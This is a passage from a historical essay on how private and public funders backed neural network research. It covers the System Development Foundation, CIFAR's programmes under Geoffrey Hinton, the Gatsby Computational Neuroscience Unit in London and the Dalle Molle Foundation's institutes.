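### A much larger grant to Stanford

The foundation put far more money into the Center for the Study of Language and Information (CSLI) at Stanford, where philosophers, linguists, logicians and computer scientists studied how language carries meaning. Its leading figures included the logician Jon Barwise and the philosopher John Perry. The centre grew out of several smaller proposals that researchers sent to the foundation in 1982 and 1983. They submitted a formal joint proposal in June 1983, and its file includes papers for a special meeting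 of the trustees.

Accounts differ on how many millions the centre's grant was worth, but the paperwork suggests its scale. Hinton's grant had three lettered parts, while the centre's had at least ten. The centre produced five annual reports, some in two volumes, and received regular site visits. The foundation's files also contain a 1987 impact study of the centre and a draft of an unofficial history.

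The Stanford grant makes it hard to credit the foundation with foreseeing the success of neural networks. If the size of a grant measures a funder's confidence, the trustees had much more confidence in the formal study of language, which stood closer to symbolic AI, than in Hinton's neural networks. The foundation also funded Marc Raibert's work on machines that balanced while hopping, and the System Development Foundation (1986) reported a grant to Michael Waterman of the University of Southern California for the analysis of patterns in molecular biology. It gave grants for computer music and subsidised a journal in that field. A funder with over a hundred grants in eight fields can expect a few of them to look brilliant forty years later, so Smith's ability to pick neural networks in particular is harder to judge than the telephone story suggests.

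### How much it gave in all

The published totals do not agree at first sight. SNAC's *System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.)* (2016), an entry in an online catalogue of archives, quotes Stanford's summary that the foundation funded over $11 million of research in its first year and committed $25 million over the next five. With a closing payment of some $7 million to RAND and $2 million still owed to the Treasury, the total is roughly $45 million. But the sale to Burroughs had brought in more than $60 million, on which the foundation also earned investment income. At least $15 million is unaccounted for, far more than a small office would have cost to run.

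The $36 million was most likely the amount the foundation had granted and promised by about 1984, when, according to Stanford University Libraries, it had committed half of its resources. Double that is $72 million, about what $60 million would have become after a few years at the high interest rates of the early 1980s. The summary's wording fits this reading loosely, but the summary may instead leave out some grants. Total giving was therefore between about $43 million and $70 million. Hinton received less than 1 per cent of the total in either case.

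### Closing on purpose

The trustees had to distribute the money within a limited time, but they also believed it would have more effect if they spent it quickly than if they spread it over many years. A foundation that keeps $60 million invested and spends 5 per cent a year has $3 million a year for all eight of its fields. Spending the same $60 million over seven years provides more than $8 million a year, even before investment income.

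In 1984, with half the money committed, the trustees stopped encouraging new proposals and decided to concentrate on existing projects and closely related work. Smith stayed on as a consultant, and Carl York replaced him as Director of Program Administration, a title that reflected the job's shift towards administration. The staff cleared out pending proposals that did not fit the new focus. According to SNAC's entry, funding for new projects ended in 1984, but the files include new grant numbers from 1985 to 1988, so the foundation evidently kept making new grants to people it already knew. It had been open to other applicants for about three years.

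The staff knew in August 1984 that the foundation would close in about 1988, and in 1986 the trustees set the date at 30 June 1988. Employees who stayed to the end qualified for severance pay. Some grants ran past the closing date, and for these the trustees followed SDC's 1956 founding documents, which directed any surplus to RAND or a similar tax-exempt research institution. They gave RAND about $7 million, and RAND took legal responsibility for the remaining grants up to that amount. Researchers sent their accounts to RAND and their research reports to Stanford's library, which expected the last grants to end in 1993.

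The trustees also wanted to leave a record. They hoped to hold a symposium in each of the eight fields, but researchers talked them out of it. One linguist thought it was too early for a retrospective in such a new field, and the effort and money would do more good in current research. The foundation settled for three symposia and four workshops, and in 1989 MIT Press published five books in the series, one of them titled *Computational Neuroscience*. The foundation paid Stanford to organise its archive and to study its influence on science. It had also given Stanford shares, research grants and the language centre, so the fullest account of the foundation comes from an interested party.

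### What the grantees gained and lost

The foundation's burst of spending came at a good time for neural networks. Smith was offering money in 1982, when few others were, and by the time the foundation closed the field was booming. At about that time, The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* reported that DARPA was preparing two-year "seed grants" for neural networks, after a study from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had suggested that funding should increase over the next eight years. These grants were short, and DARPA's question, whether neural networks had advantages over conventional computers, was narrower than Smith's. But a neural network researcher who lost the foundation's support in 1988 had somewhere else to apply, while grantees in computer music probably found that support harder to replace.

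The foundation's closure hurt neural network researchers when their subject fell out of favour again in the mid-1990s, because nobody like Smith was there to ring them up. Its early grants had helped to train people and establish ideas that lasted, but it had no money left to support them.

A permanent version of the foundation, spending 5 per cent of its endowment a year, would have had $3 million annually, or $375,000 for each of its eight fields if divided equally. That is more than the whole of Hinton's grant, and the foundation could have spent it every year on neuroscience and the same amount on unconventional computing. It could have funded Hinton in 1982 and several people like him in 1998, although inflation would have reduced the value of the grants unless the investments kept pace. It could not have funded the Stanford centre on anything like the same scale, because a grant that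 large required spending the endowment quickly.

The case for closing is that later trustees and staff might have moved the money to something more respectable. A permanent foundation would have needed people in 1998 who still wanted to fund research that would not work for a long time, when most experts had given up on neural networks. Tyler had led the board since before the first grants, and Smith had left after three years. By spending everything, the original trustees prevented anyone from changing their policy, but also from continuing it.

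## CIFAR's programme on neural computation, from 2004

By the time neural networks fell out of favour again in the mid-1990s, the System Development Foundation had spent its money and closed. People usually credit the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity in Toronto, with keeping the subject going after that. The first of its two AI programmes began in 1983 and brought Geoffrey Hinton to Canada, but it ended in the 1990s, just as neural networks were losing support. The second began in 2004 on about half a million Canadian dollars (C$) a year, and Hinton led it for ten years.

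### An institute without laboratories

In 1978 John Leyerle, a dean at the University of Toronto, began rallying support for a Canadian centre for basic research in every field from the humanities to the life sciences. According to CIFAR's *Our Story*, he and his allies founded the institute in 1981 and opened it the next year, with Fraser Mustard as its first president.

CIFAR brings together researchers from different universities and disciplines around one broad question. It appoints them as fellows and pays for some of their time and for their meetings. The fellows stay at their own universities, which pay their salaries, while research councils and other agencies pay for most of the students, equipment and laboratories. A programme is therefore cheap, but it can only help people who already have a job and a laboratory.

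CIFAR does give small grants for research itself. CIFAR (2025) reported 73 "Catalyst" grants in a year, totalling C$3.8 million, or about C$52,000 each. It also reported that projects it had seeded raised more than C$229 million from other funders that year, though some of these projects would presumably have found money anyway.

Most of CIFAR's funding is public. CIFAR's *It's only impossible until it's not* lists the organisation's first three donors as a wine company, an aerospace company and the Gordon family's foundation. The province of Ontario also contributed from the start, and the Rockefeller Foundation joined in 1983. Banks, insurers and the federal government followed. CIFAR received its first endowment gift in 2008, four years after the second AI programme began, so until then it probably paid for that programme out of government agreements and current donations.

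Governments can end such agreements quickly. In 2018 Ontario promised CIFAR C$4 million a year for five years, but in 2019 a new government stopped paying after the first instalment (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2019). By then neural networks were very fashionable, and CIFAR was famous for having supported them. CIFAR's current list of government supporters includes Canada, Alberta and Québec, but not Ontario.

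### The first programme, 1983 to the 1990s

CIFAR called its first programme Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Society. Its research council had discussed combining neuroscience, vision, perception and robotics, and the first senior fellow was a neurologist, William Tatton. CIFAR credits the programme with advances in computer vision and in knowledge representation, the study of how to store facts in a form that a program can reason with. Knowledge representation belongs to symbolic AI, so the programme was broad, with a place for neural networks. CIFAR launched it between the two AI winters, when the field was doing well.

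CIFAR's timeline lists Hinton in its first group of researchers in 1983, but he was then at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, confirms that he became a fellow in 1987, when he moved to Toronto. His Toronto colleague Graeme Hirst recalls in Toronto Global's *The Toronto Region AI Origin Story* that the prevailing view in AI at the time was that neural networks "were going nowhere".

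Hirst's memory may be accurate for AI departments, but Hinton was not short of money. Hinton (2015), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists his grants by year. The Office of Naval Research gave him and James McClelland US$394,843 for 1986 and 1987, starting the day after his last System Development Foundation grant ended. He also had a grant from the National Science Foundation and a share of US$200,000 from the Sloan Foundation, and within a year of his move Apple and DuPont were paying him to look for applications. CIFAR gave him time for research alongside his teaching. Hinton told Do (2025), in *Reach 2025*, that he came to Canada "partly because CIFAR offered me a fellowship".

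The first programme's exact end date is unclear. CIFAR writes that its researchers made important contributions "for the next decade", which points to about 1993. Hinton's fellowship lasted until 1998, when he left to set up a research unit in London, so either the programme ran longer than CIFAR's phrase suggests or his fellowship continued after the programme ended. He returned to Toronto in October 2001 but did not become a CIFAR fellow again until 2004, evidently because there was no suitable programme.

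CIFAR's histories give no reason for the closure. Falling interest in AI could have been the cause, but CIFAR closes programmes quite regularly. Its programme on social interactions and well-being ran from 2005 to 2017, and the one on institutions and economic growth ended in 2019, five years before two of its former fellows, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, won the Nobel prize in economics. An institute with a limited budget has to close old programmes, including good ones, to take up new questions, and the AI programme may have closed for that reason.

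Whatever the reason, CIFAR ended its support for AI after ten to fifteen years. As a result, it had no programme for neural network researchers during about half of their worst years, 1995 to 2007. Hinton had other funding. In 1994 he shared a four-year federal grant of C$669,376 with three colleagues, and in 1996 he won a five-year grant from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), Canada's main funder of university science. Losing CIFAR's support would have been harder on a younger researcher without his reputation.

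### A meeting in Vancouver

Hinton approached CIFAR with a new idea soon after he returned. The institute moved towards it gradually, holding workshops on the future of machine learning in Toronto in July 2002 and on neural computation in Vancouver in December 2003. In 2003 it also gave Hinton C$10,000 to develop a proposal, which he wrote with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, David Fleet of Toronto and others. CIFAR approved it in 2004.

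They had to convince Mel Silverman, who recommended new programmes to the institute. According to a news feature that the blog Maximus and Me (2016) reposted, he met about fifteen of them, including computer scientists, biologists and engineers, at a Vancouver hotel. Someone in the group, apparently Hinton, told him they were "kind of weird" and would suit CIFAR if it wanted to take a risk. Silverman was a physician, and the reporter supposed that a computer scientist would have turned them down.

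Silverman remembered being struck by the ambition of the problem and by the researchers' willingness to risk their professional standing. He also noticed that the room went quiet whenever Hinton spoke. As an outsider, he could not judge the mathematics, so these were sensible things to look at, but they are weak evidence that an idea is right. Cranks can also be ambitious, persistent and devoted to a leader. The researchers' careers were better evidence. Few of Hinton's peers doubted his ability, although most doubted his approach. He was a Fellow of the Royal Society, had helped to write the best-known paper on backpropagation, and already held a large personal award from the Canadian government.

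The programme was called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Its proposed aims were to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to use the results to build machines that learn in a similar way. Like the San Diego group's grants from the National Science Foundation, the programme could therefore appeal to people with no opinion on neural networks as engineering. The emphasis on the brain was probably sincere as well as convenient. Hinton's first degree was in experimental psychology, and several of the programme's workshops were about biology, including one on a class of nerve cells that inhibit others.

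*Meet the Man Google Hired to Make AI a Reality* (2014) describes the programme as an invitation-only group whose members Hinton picked. Early members included Bengio, Yann LeCun of New York University, Andrew Ng of Stanford, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung and Max Welling, a physicist by training, as well as Fleet, Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey and Nando de Freitas in Canada. CIFAR made one risky decision, to back Hinton, and let him choose the other members. This spared the members from arguing with sceptics at every meeting, but a neural network researcher whom Hinton did not think highly of had little chance of joining.

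In 2014, CIFAR made its first worldwide call for programme ideas. It received nearly 300 letters and launched four programmes, about one for every 75 letters. It is hard to say whether the neural computation proposal would have been chosen in such a competition, since few of the people comparing it with the others would have spent a day with the researchers who proposed it.

### Half a million dollars a year

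The best evidence for the programme's budget is Hinton's own list of grants, which includes C$2.5 million from CIFAR in 2004 for a five-year programme and another C$2.5 million in 2009 for a five-year renewal. The two awards total C$5 million over ten years, or C$500,000 a year.

The news feature about Silverman gives "about $10 million over 10 years", twice Hinton's figure. Its writer may have included costs that CIFAR paid outside Hinton's award, such as its own staff, or may have rounded up from Silverman's memory of events twelve years earlier. Hinton's figure is more reliable because he directed the programme and listed the two awards separately, with their terms. He labelled American dollars as such after his move, so the sums are almost certainly Canadian. CIFAR's total costs may have been somewhat higher, but C$500,000 a year is the best estimate of what the researchers had to spend.

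If CIFAR had divided this equally among the fifteen or so people at the Vancouver meeting, each would have received about C$33,000 a year, with nothing left for the meetings. The System Development Foundation had given Hinton far more. According to his list, it awarded him US$571,223 between October 1982 and December 1985, or about US$176,000 a year. The total is well above the US$350,000 in the telephone story.

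Hinton's other funding was much larger than his share of the CIFAR money. In 2005 he had C$121,000 a year from NSERC and C$200,000 a year from a Canada Research Chair, a seven-year federal award. Together these came to nearly two-thirds of the whole CIFAR programme's budget. In 2002 the Canada Foundation for Innovation and the Ontario Innovation Trust, both public bodies, had given him C$487,714 for computers, about as much as CIFAR spent on the programme in a year. The Canada Foundation for Innovation also helped Bengio's laboratory, according to its *The great minds behind intelligent machines*.

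The news feature is therefore wrong that CIFAR was "pretty much the only organization" to back research on neural networks at the time. Other Canadian funders supported neural network researchers as individual scientists, without having to judge whether neural networks had a future. CIFAR was one of very few organizations that funded them as a group.

### What the money bought

Most of the money went on bringing people together. Between 2004 and early 2012, Hinton helped to organise seventeen CIFAR workshops and seven summer schools. Many workshops took place in Vancouver in December, when the NIPS conference was there, which presumably saved on air fares. Their subjects ranged from the perception of human motion to "Using GPUs for Machine Learning" (GPUs are graphics processors), in May 2011.

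Hinton modelled CIFAR's summer schools for students on the Connectionist Summer Schools that he and Terrence Sejnowski had helped to run between 1986 and 1990 (Bawagan 2018, *CIFAR Summer School brings together the next generation of AI researchers*). The first CIFAR school opened in Toronto in 2005 with 28 participants. Few universities taught the methods then, so students had to learn from the few people who already knew how to make the networks work. Much of this skill consisted of practical tricks that nobody had written down properly, such as how large to make the first random weights, so students gained a good deal from spending a week with these people.

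The students seem to have benefited more than the professors, at least as measured by joint papers. Hinton published dozens of refereed papers between 2004 and 2014, none with Bengio or LeCun. But Hugo Larochelle, who attended the first summer school as Bengio's student, wrote two papers with Hinton in 2010 and 2011, and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, who had been LeCun's student, wrote several with Hinton from 2010. Co-authorship is a limited measure, because professors can change one another's minds without writing anything together. Still, the movement of students between the three laboratories is one of the few documented effects of the programme, and it is what one would expect from funding meetings.

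The programme also helped morale. The roughly ten students in Hinton's Toronto laboratory in the early 2000s felt like outsiders, according to a Toronto Life profile, and jobs in the field were scarce. At a summer school, students like these could learn that similar laboratories existed elsewhere and meet people who might one day hire them.

### Renewal before success

CIFAR reviews its programmes about every five years, and a committee of outside advisers oversees each one. CIFAR's page for the programme, now called *Learning in Machines & Brains*, lists renewals in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025. Hinton dates the first renewal to 2009, probably because the new money started then.

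The 2008 renewal tested CIFAR's patience, since the network that won the ImageNet contest was still four years away. The programme could point to a 2006 paper in which Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh described a way to train networks with many layers, which until then had usually learned badly from random starting weights. In their method, the first layer learns to model the raw data without being given right answers. Its output becomes the data for the second layer, which learns in the same way, and so on to the top. Backpropagation then adjusts the whole network, which is easier because the earlier training has produced better starting weights. Hinton and his student Ruslan Salakhutdinov published a related paper in *Science*, also in 2006.

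By 2008, companies had shown only slight interest. Microsoft had sent Hinton an unsolicited C$10,000 in 2007, and Google gave him C$40,000 the next year. In 2013, after ImageNet, Google gave Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Zemel and Salakhutdinov C$1 million for two years, which matched CIFAR's yearly budget for the whole programme. A funder that waited for industry to be convinced would have started about nine years after CIFAR's first grant and five years after its first renewal.

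A five-year term is long enough to complete a doctorate, but it was too short for this research to prove itself. The programme needed CIFAR to renew it on the strength of promising papers, and CIFAR did. The later renewals are weak evidence of patience, because by 2014 neural networks no longer needed a patient funder. Hinton stepped down at about that time, and Bengio and LeCun took over as co-directors. The programme continues, with fellows who also work at Google DeepMind and other AI companies.

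### Did the programme revive neural networks?

The claims for the programme vary in strength. According to CIFAR, Hinton and his colleagues together confirmed his conviction about neural networks. BloombergQuint's *Apple and Its Rivals Bet Their Futures on These Men's Dreams* credits CIFAR with attracting a small group to Canada when the subject was unfashionable and encouraging its members to stick to their beliefs. The *Toronto Star* reporter Kate Allen, quoted in ArnoldIT's *Neural Networks Finally Have Their Day* (2015), wrote that anyone in machine learning would probably name Hinton, Bengio or LeCun as having kept the research alive. Her statement supports crediting CIFAR only if the three scientists would have given up or achieved much less without it.

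They would probably not have given up. All three had published on neural networks through the 1990s. Hinton had worked on them since the 1970s, through much harder times, and in 2004 he had a chair, a research grant and a room full of computers.

The other explanation for the revival is that computers became powerful enough. University of Toronto Magazine says neural networks failed to catch on in the 1980s because computers were too slow to process enough data, and The Walrus' *How We Finally Taught Machines to Think* describes modern AI as the ideas of scientists like Hinton combined with enormous computing power. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network on some ten million pictures, and it learned to respond to cats' faces. Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google* attributed the advance to "throwing more computation at the problem". CIFAR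 displays a picture from the same experiment on the programme's page.

The ImageNet result also fits this explanation. The winning network learned by backpropagation, an algorithm from the 1980s, rather than by the layer-by-layer method of 2006. It was trained on two graphics processors and more than a million labelled photographs, and CIFAR had supplied neither the processors nor the photographs. A smaller collection of 60,000 pictures, which Hinton's group released in 2009, does bear CIFAR's name and became a standard test for the field. The network also included newer ideas from Hinton's laboratory, such as randomly switching off units during training so that they do not rely on one another.

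Researchers still had to think neural networks worth training on the faster chips and larger datasets, at a time when most experts did not, and several of those who did were in the programme. Andrew Ng helped report the 70-fold speed-up on graphics processors in 2009 and also worked on Google's network of 2012. Ilya Sutskever, one of the three people who built the ImageNet network, had attended the summer school. The computing explanation and the CIFAR explanation are therefore less opposed than they look, since the programme's members were often the ones using the new machines.

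The best evidence that the revival would have come anyway is that people outside the programme were making similar progress. Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory won its traffic-sign contest using graphics processors and without CIFAR's money. Even the remarks that the C.D. Howe Institute (2025) published from a conference it held with CIFAR include a note that "every success has many mothers" and that many people think Schmidhuber has had too little credit. With cheap processors, a large public set of photographs and at least one capable group elsewhere, somebody would very likely have won ImageNet with a neural network within a few years of 2012. The programme may have brought the date forward by a year or two. It probably had more effect on how many trained people were ready when companies started hiring, and on where they had studied.

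The programme's part in making Canada a centre of AI is also easy to overstate. When Ontario cut CIFAR's money in 2019, Hinton said that without CIFAR "I would never have moved here". He was defending an organisation that had long supported him, and his later statement that he moved "partly" because of it is probably nearer the truth. He was also talking about his move in 1987, long before the second programme. When that programme began, Bengio was already in Montréal and Hinton had been back from London for three years, and LeCun stayed in New York. If CIFAR's money changed where neural network research happened, it did so mostly through a fellowship in the first programme, which CIFAR had set up with robots and computer vision in mind.

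## The Gatsby Charitable Foundation's unit in London

Between his two periods as a CIFAR fellow, Geoffrey Hinton worked in London at a research unit funded by David Sainsbury, a member of the British supermarket family. Sainsbury set up the Gatsby Charitable Foundation in 1967 and has since given it more than £1.7 billion. In 1998 the foundation opened a Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London (UCL), with Hinton as director. Computational neuroscience uses mathematical models and simulations to work out how the brain processes information. Sainsbury's money still funds the unit.

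### Ten million pounds for ten years

*Pounds 10m centre to unlock brain's secrets* (Hinde, January 1998) reported a £10 million gift for a unit that would use ideas from AI, neural networks and statistics to model the brain. The unit already had four researchers: Hinton and Zoubin Ghahramani from Toronto, Peter Dayan from MIT and Zhaoping Li from Hong Kong. *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit*, a 2005 description still available on the Polish website neuroinf.pl, says that the unit was created in July 1998 and that the foundation had funded it for an initial ten years.

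Times Higher Education reported at the opening that the unit would employ 100 scientists. This can't have been right, because £1 million a year would have come to £10,000 each, less than a junior researcher's salary. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit* gives a more believable size of about 35 people, made up of five faculty members, about ten postdoctoral researchers, about fifteen research students and five support staff. That would have come to roughly £29,000 each. The unit has since grown to about 50 people, or 60 by another count.

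At the time, £1 million was worth about C$2.4 million, nearly five times what CIFAR later spent each year on Hinton's programme. Gatsby paid for salaries and a laboratory, while CIFAR brought together people who already had them.

The foundation generally refuses unsolicited applications and chooses its own subjects, and Sainsbury had studied psychology as well as history at Cambridge. The decision to fund the unit did not start with a panel, and outside experts judged the unit only after it existed. Charles Smith at the System Development Foundation had similarly picked the researcher first and sent the proposal out for review afterwards.

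The choice was less contrarian than Hinton's appointment makes it look. Speakers at the unit's 21st-birthday symposium remembered theoretical neuroscience and machine learning as growing fields in 1998, according to the Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Annual Report* (2020). The unit's original aim, quoted in the foundation's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit*, was to build "neurobiologically realistic and computationally sound models" of how the brain computes. As in San Diego twenty years earlier, researchers could work on neural networks within brain science, where the work was respectable.

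### Core funding and five-year reviews

Most grants pay for a project, but Gatsby funds the unit as a whole, an arrangement known as *core funding*. According to the Sainsbury Family Charitable Trusts' *Neuroscience*, the funding covers researchers, facilities, technical and support staff, and overheads, and the unit can move money between these as needed. The foundation copied the model from the Sainsbury Laboratory in Norwich, a plant-disease institute it has supported since 1987.

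A faculty member with core funding can keep a group together without winning a grant. Researchers can still apply for outside money, and some do, but if they are rejected they miss out on an extra post instead of losing their whole research programme. The unit also runs a four-year doctoral programme. Under the initial ten-year promise, it could admit a student in any of the first six years knowing that the money would last until the student finished.

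Hinton went back to Toronto in 2001, after only three years, but the arrangement survived. Because the grant belonged to the unit, it did not follow him. Dayan, who had been there from the start, became director. The programme Hinton later led for CIFAR depended much more on him.

After the first ten years, the foundation has renewed its support in blocks of about five years. Before each renewal, a panel of international experts assesses the unit's research and its plans for the next block. The fourth review took place in 2021. If the reviews were about five years apart, the first was in about 2006, two years before the initial money ran out. In that case, the unit worked through most of the worst period for neural networks, 1995 to 2007, without a full review, though it had a scientific advisory board throughout.

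Every review the foundation has described was favourable. That may reflect the quality of the work, but the foundation chose the field, built the unit and publishes the summaries, so it would be unlikely to report a bad review.

Only the first block has a published total. For later years the foundation's accounts usually combine the unit with the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a much larger institute for experiments on brain circuits that Gatsby set up at UCL with Wellcome, a British medical research charity. Combined payments to UCL for the two were £2.4 million in 2019/20 and £20.7 million in 2024/25. The Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Annual Report* (2025) lists £5.33 million due to the unit alone in 2025/26. Five years at that rate would come to about £27 million, but this is only a rough guide because payments vary so much from year to year. Prices have about doubled since 1998, so after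 inflation the unit's annual income may be between two and three times what it was at the start, while the number of people has grown by about half.

### Learning without answers

Hinton's main result in London concerned unsupervised learning, in which a network learns the structure of its data without anyone giving it the right answers. He was still working on the Boltzmann machine, the network that had drawn him away from editing *Parallel Distributed Processing*. In the simplified version he used, one layer of units holds the data and a second layer holds its features, such as the edges in a picture. Training is supposed to find weights that make patterns like the examples probable and all other patterns improbable.

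The exact rule raises a weight in proportion to how often the two units it connects are on together when the data layer holds a real example. It lowers the weight in proportion to how often they are on together when the network runs freely and generates its own patterns. This second frequency is slow to measure, because the network has to run for a long time before the patterns it generates are typical of it.

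Hinton published a shortcut, *contrastive divergence*, in 2002. The network starts from a real example, produces one reconstruction of it, and stops. If *v* is the state of the data unit and *h* the state of the feature unit (1 for on, 0 for off), the change in the weight between them is

Δw = ε (⟨vh⟩ with examples − ⟨vh⟩ with reconstructions)

where the angle brackets mean an average over many examples and ε is a small number that sets the size of the step. If both units are on in 60 per cent of the examples but only 45 per cent of the reconstructions, the weight rises by 0.15ε. The result is only approximately what the exact rule would give, but it usually works and takes a fraction of the time.

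Each layer learned this way in the layer-by-layer method of 2006. Simon Osindero, one of Hinton's two co-authors on the 2006 paper, had been a doctoral student at the Gatsby unit. The other, Yee-Whye Teh, later joined its staff, and David Sainsbury's website lists him among the faculty. Some of the credit that usually goes to CIFAR therefore belongs to Gatsby. But the Sainsbury trusts claim too much when they write that Hinton "dramatically pushed forward" deep learning during his time at the unit. He left after three years with a useful tool, but the networks that made deep learning famous came more than ten years later and did not need it.

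### Learning from reward

Dayan studied how animals learn from reward. In 1997, shortly before he moved to London, he, Wolfram Schultz and Read Montague showed that a reinforcement learning algorithm matched the activity of monkey brain cells that release the chemical dopamine. The algorithm predicts future reward and learns from its errors. The error at each moment is the reward just received, plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction. The dopamine cells fired when a monkey got juice it did not expect. Once a light reliably came before the juice, they fired at the light and no longer at the juice. If the light came on and no juice followed, their activity dropped when the juice was due.

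At the unit, Dayan worked with Nathaniel Daw and Yael Niv on why rats sometimes keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. A rat with a little training stops pressing if it has just eaten its fill of the food, but a rat with a lot of training keeps pressing. In their 2005 model, the brain has two ways to choose an action. It can work through the likely consequences step by step, which requires little experience but introduces errors at each step. Or it can look up a stored value for the action, which is quick, but the value is slow to learn and does not change when the rat stops being hungry. If the brain relies on whichever estimate is more certain, it will plan at first and act from habit later, as the rats do.

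Dayan was still director when he won the Brain Prize, a major international award for neuroscience (University of Edinburgh, *Peter Dayan wins the Brain Prize*, 2024). Researchers at the unit only had to show that reinforcement learning and neural networks were useful for thinking about animals such as rats and monkeys, not that they were good engineering.

### The people who passed through

The unit's best-known connection is with DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met at the unit, according to Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind*, and founded the company in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman. DeepMind first became famous for a program that learned to play old video games by combining a neural network with reinforcement learning, the two subjects the unit had studied side by side.

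Gatsby's money was only part of what led to DeepMind. Suleyman did not come from the unit. Hassabis had taken his doctorate elsewhere at UCL, and Wellcome paid for his fellowship at the unit. The unit provided a place where people interested in brains were likely to meet people interested in machines. Such a place is hard to plan for and easy to lose if everyone is on a separate short grant.

Other former members have gone to Uber, Amazon and Alibaba, but the 2020 report says that most stayed in universities, which probably matters more for a research field. A unit with about fifteen doctoral students at a time produces only three or four graduates a year, but over 28 years that adds up to around a hundred, many of whom have students of their own.

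### What if the donor stops?

All of the foundation's money has come from Sainsbury. According to the Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *David Sainsbury*, he and the trustees set its direction and approve all its activities. He also has lifelong power to appoint the trustees. If he had turned against computational neuroscience, the foundation would have had no other donor to argue with him.

The trustees have protected their grantees well against bad markets. Their policy is to hold enough cash and similar assets to cover at least three years of grants, so that they never have to sell shares when prices are low. The portfolio lost about £28 million when the Covid-19 pandemic hit markets in early 2020, but the foundation still paid out £52.1 million in grants that financial year and £50.5 million in the next. These reserves don't protect a grantee if the trustees change their minds or the foundation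 closes.

Sainsbury planned for the foundation to close. UK Fundraising's *Lord Sainsbury becomes UK's first £1 billion charity donor* (2009) reported that Sainsbury, who was born in 1940, wanted the funds spent in his lifetime and did not want to create an endowment for future giving. The trustees said they intended to "spend out the assets" in their 2020 report and again in the Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Annual Report* (2021). In 2025 they did not repeat this in their financial overview or future plans, and wrote only that they expected to keep supporting long-standing major beneficiaries "for the immediate future".

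The foundation may have dropped its plan to spend out its endowment, or simply stopped mentioning it. Its accounts are consistent with a slow spend-out. The endowment was £604.4 million in April 2022, according to the Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Report and Accounts* (2023), and £466.3 million three years later, even though Sainsbury gave another £73 million in the last of those years. But the 2009 article put the money he had set aside for the foundation's future grants at £465 million, so after sixteen years of spending it had about the same amount, before adjusting for inflation.

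Without new gifts, the foundation's endowment would last about four years at the 2024/25 rate of spending, or nearly eight at the lower rate of the year before. This is a short time for a foundation that supports 28-year-old institutions, but the unit is a small part of its spending. A separate endowment of about £107 million, with 5 per cent spent each year, would cover the £5.33 million due in 2025/26. That endowment would take less than a quarter of what the foundation holds, so the trustees could make the unit permanent and still give away most of their money. The plant laboratory in Norwich has begun to build a long-term fund from royalties on its inventions. Theorists seldom have royalties, so the London unit would need a gift.

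The trustees who will decide are changing. In 2021 none of the three was a Sainsbury, but in 2025 two of the four were, and the Charity Commission's *Trustees* page dates their appointments to 2023 and 2024. This looks like preparation for a time when the founder is no longer in charge. Family members may feel more bound by his wishes than outsiders would, or they may have causes of their own. The foundation has let neuroscience grants lapse before. In 2019/20 it was helping to fund a centre for neural circuits at Oxford, which is not named among the grants due in 2025/26.

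If the trustees decided to stop funding the unit, the five-year blocks would give it some warning, but not quite enough for every doctoral student to finish. A student who starts in the fourth year of a block is still there two years after it ends. An orderly closure would need extra money for these students, like the money the System Development Foundation left with RAND for its unfinished grants.

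The neighbouring Sainsbury Wellcome Centre would be of limited help to the unit if Gatsby left. Gatsby combined its latest reviews of the two, and at a joint symposium they announced new posts to bring them closer together, as the centre's *Asking hard questions* (2026) reported. Wellcome also funds the centre and has renewed its core grant, according to 360Giving's *Sainsbury Wellcome Centre Core Grant Renewal*. But Gatsby owed the centre £32.6 million for 2025/26 alone. Although some of that was probably for a new building, both institutions would lose a large part of their income at once if Gatsby withdrew.

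If Gatsby withdrew today, other funders would probably replace it, because machine learning is fashionable and the unit's former members are influential. Replacements would have been much harder to find in 2003, when Hinton had already left and most experts had given up on neural networks. The initial ten years of funding, which ran until 2008, covered this period, when the unit most needed a promise it could rely on. An institute can survive losing its donor even in bad years, as IDSIA, the Swiss institute where Jürgen Schmidhuber worked, did when its founding donor's support ended.

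## The Dalle Molle Foundation, IDSIA and the long neglect of LSTM

IDSIA survived the loss of its donor because Swiss public bodies already paid much of its costs. The institute, in Lugano, is best known for its work on long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network that processes sequences and can keep information over many steps. Most researchers ignored LSTM for more than ten years, until companies used it for speech recognition on billions of phones. A private foundation set up IDSIA, but very little of the foundation's money went into LSTM.

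### A liqueur maker's institutes

Angelo Dalle Molle (1908–2002) was a Venetian industrialist who invented Cynar, an artichoke liqueur. According to the Dalle Molle Foundation's *Angello Dalle Molle*, he believed that technology should free people from tedious tasks and never enslave them. At an anniversary event reported by Lugano's university, USI (2023), his nephew recalled that Dalle Molle was already imagining car sharing in the 1960s, at his villa on the river Brenta, and that he soon spent a billion lire on computers for the family business. At the same event Carlo Lepori, a former director of IDSIA, said that Dalle Molle wanted machines to understand human beings, so that people would not have to talk to computers in binary code.

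This made language his main scientific interest. The Dalle Molle Foundation's *The Foundation* credits a Ticino politician, Ferruccio Bolla, with persuading him to put his institute in Switzerland, which has four national languages. Dalle Molle set up his foundation in Lugano in 1971. Its first institute worked on machine translation and moved to Geneva in 1976. IDSIA followed in 1988 and Idiap, in Martigny, in 1991. The Dalle Molle Foundation's *The Institutes* also lists a centre for research on medicinal plants. Dalle Molle wanted his researchers to be free of university bureaucracy, according to SUPSI, the University of Applied Sciences and Arts of Southern Switzerland, which IDSIA later joined.

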